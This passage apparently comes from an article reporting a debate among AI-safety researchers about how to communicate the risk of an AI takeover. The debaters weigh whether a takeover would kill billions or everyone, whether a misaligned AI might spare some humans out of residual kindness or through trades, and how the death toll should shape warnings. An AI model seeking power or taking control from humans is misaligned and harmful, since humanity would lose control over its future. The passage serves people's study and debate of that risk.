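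Others in the thread sided with Christiano for practical reasons. One argued by analogy that people would take much the same precautions against a 30 per cent chance of their house flooding this week as against an 80 per cent chance. Another suspected that a 50 per cent risk might even motivate people more than a 90 per cent risk, because 90 per cent sounds like a lost cause.

The gamble is also less attractive because people who survive a takeover could still live badly. The AI may have other wishes about people that outweigh its kindness, and Greenblatt counts people in a shelter on a ruined Earth as survivors. A permanent halt also isn't the only alternative to a takeover. If developers took longer and solved alignment, people could have the long lives without an even chance of dying first, although those who are already old might not live to benefit.

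Habryka had the opposite complaint, that "killing billions" makes a takeover sound too mild. A few billion deaths would undo some decades of population growth, whereas a takeover could end humanity's future. He thought it more accurate to tell people that everyone they know will die than to explain that humans in another branch might trade for their survival. Greenblatt wouldn't tell people that everyone they know will die, because he isn't sure it's more than 50 per cent likely. He suggested saying that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future and very possibly kill billions.

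Matolcsi objected most to warnings that appeal to people's love for their children. He respects utilitarians who would rather put every planet to better use than set aside a few for a rescue. But he thinks they shouldn't talk about dying children if they wouldn't give up a hundred-millionth of the universe to save those children. Soares is willing to acknowledge that aliens might buy copies of us, but he considers this too exotic to mention every time he warns about the basic danger.

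Greenblatt thinks the death toll should make little difference to what most people do about AI. He would want to prevent a takeover whether he expected it to kill 25 per cent of people or 90, because humans would lose their power either way and the future would probably be much worse.
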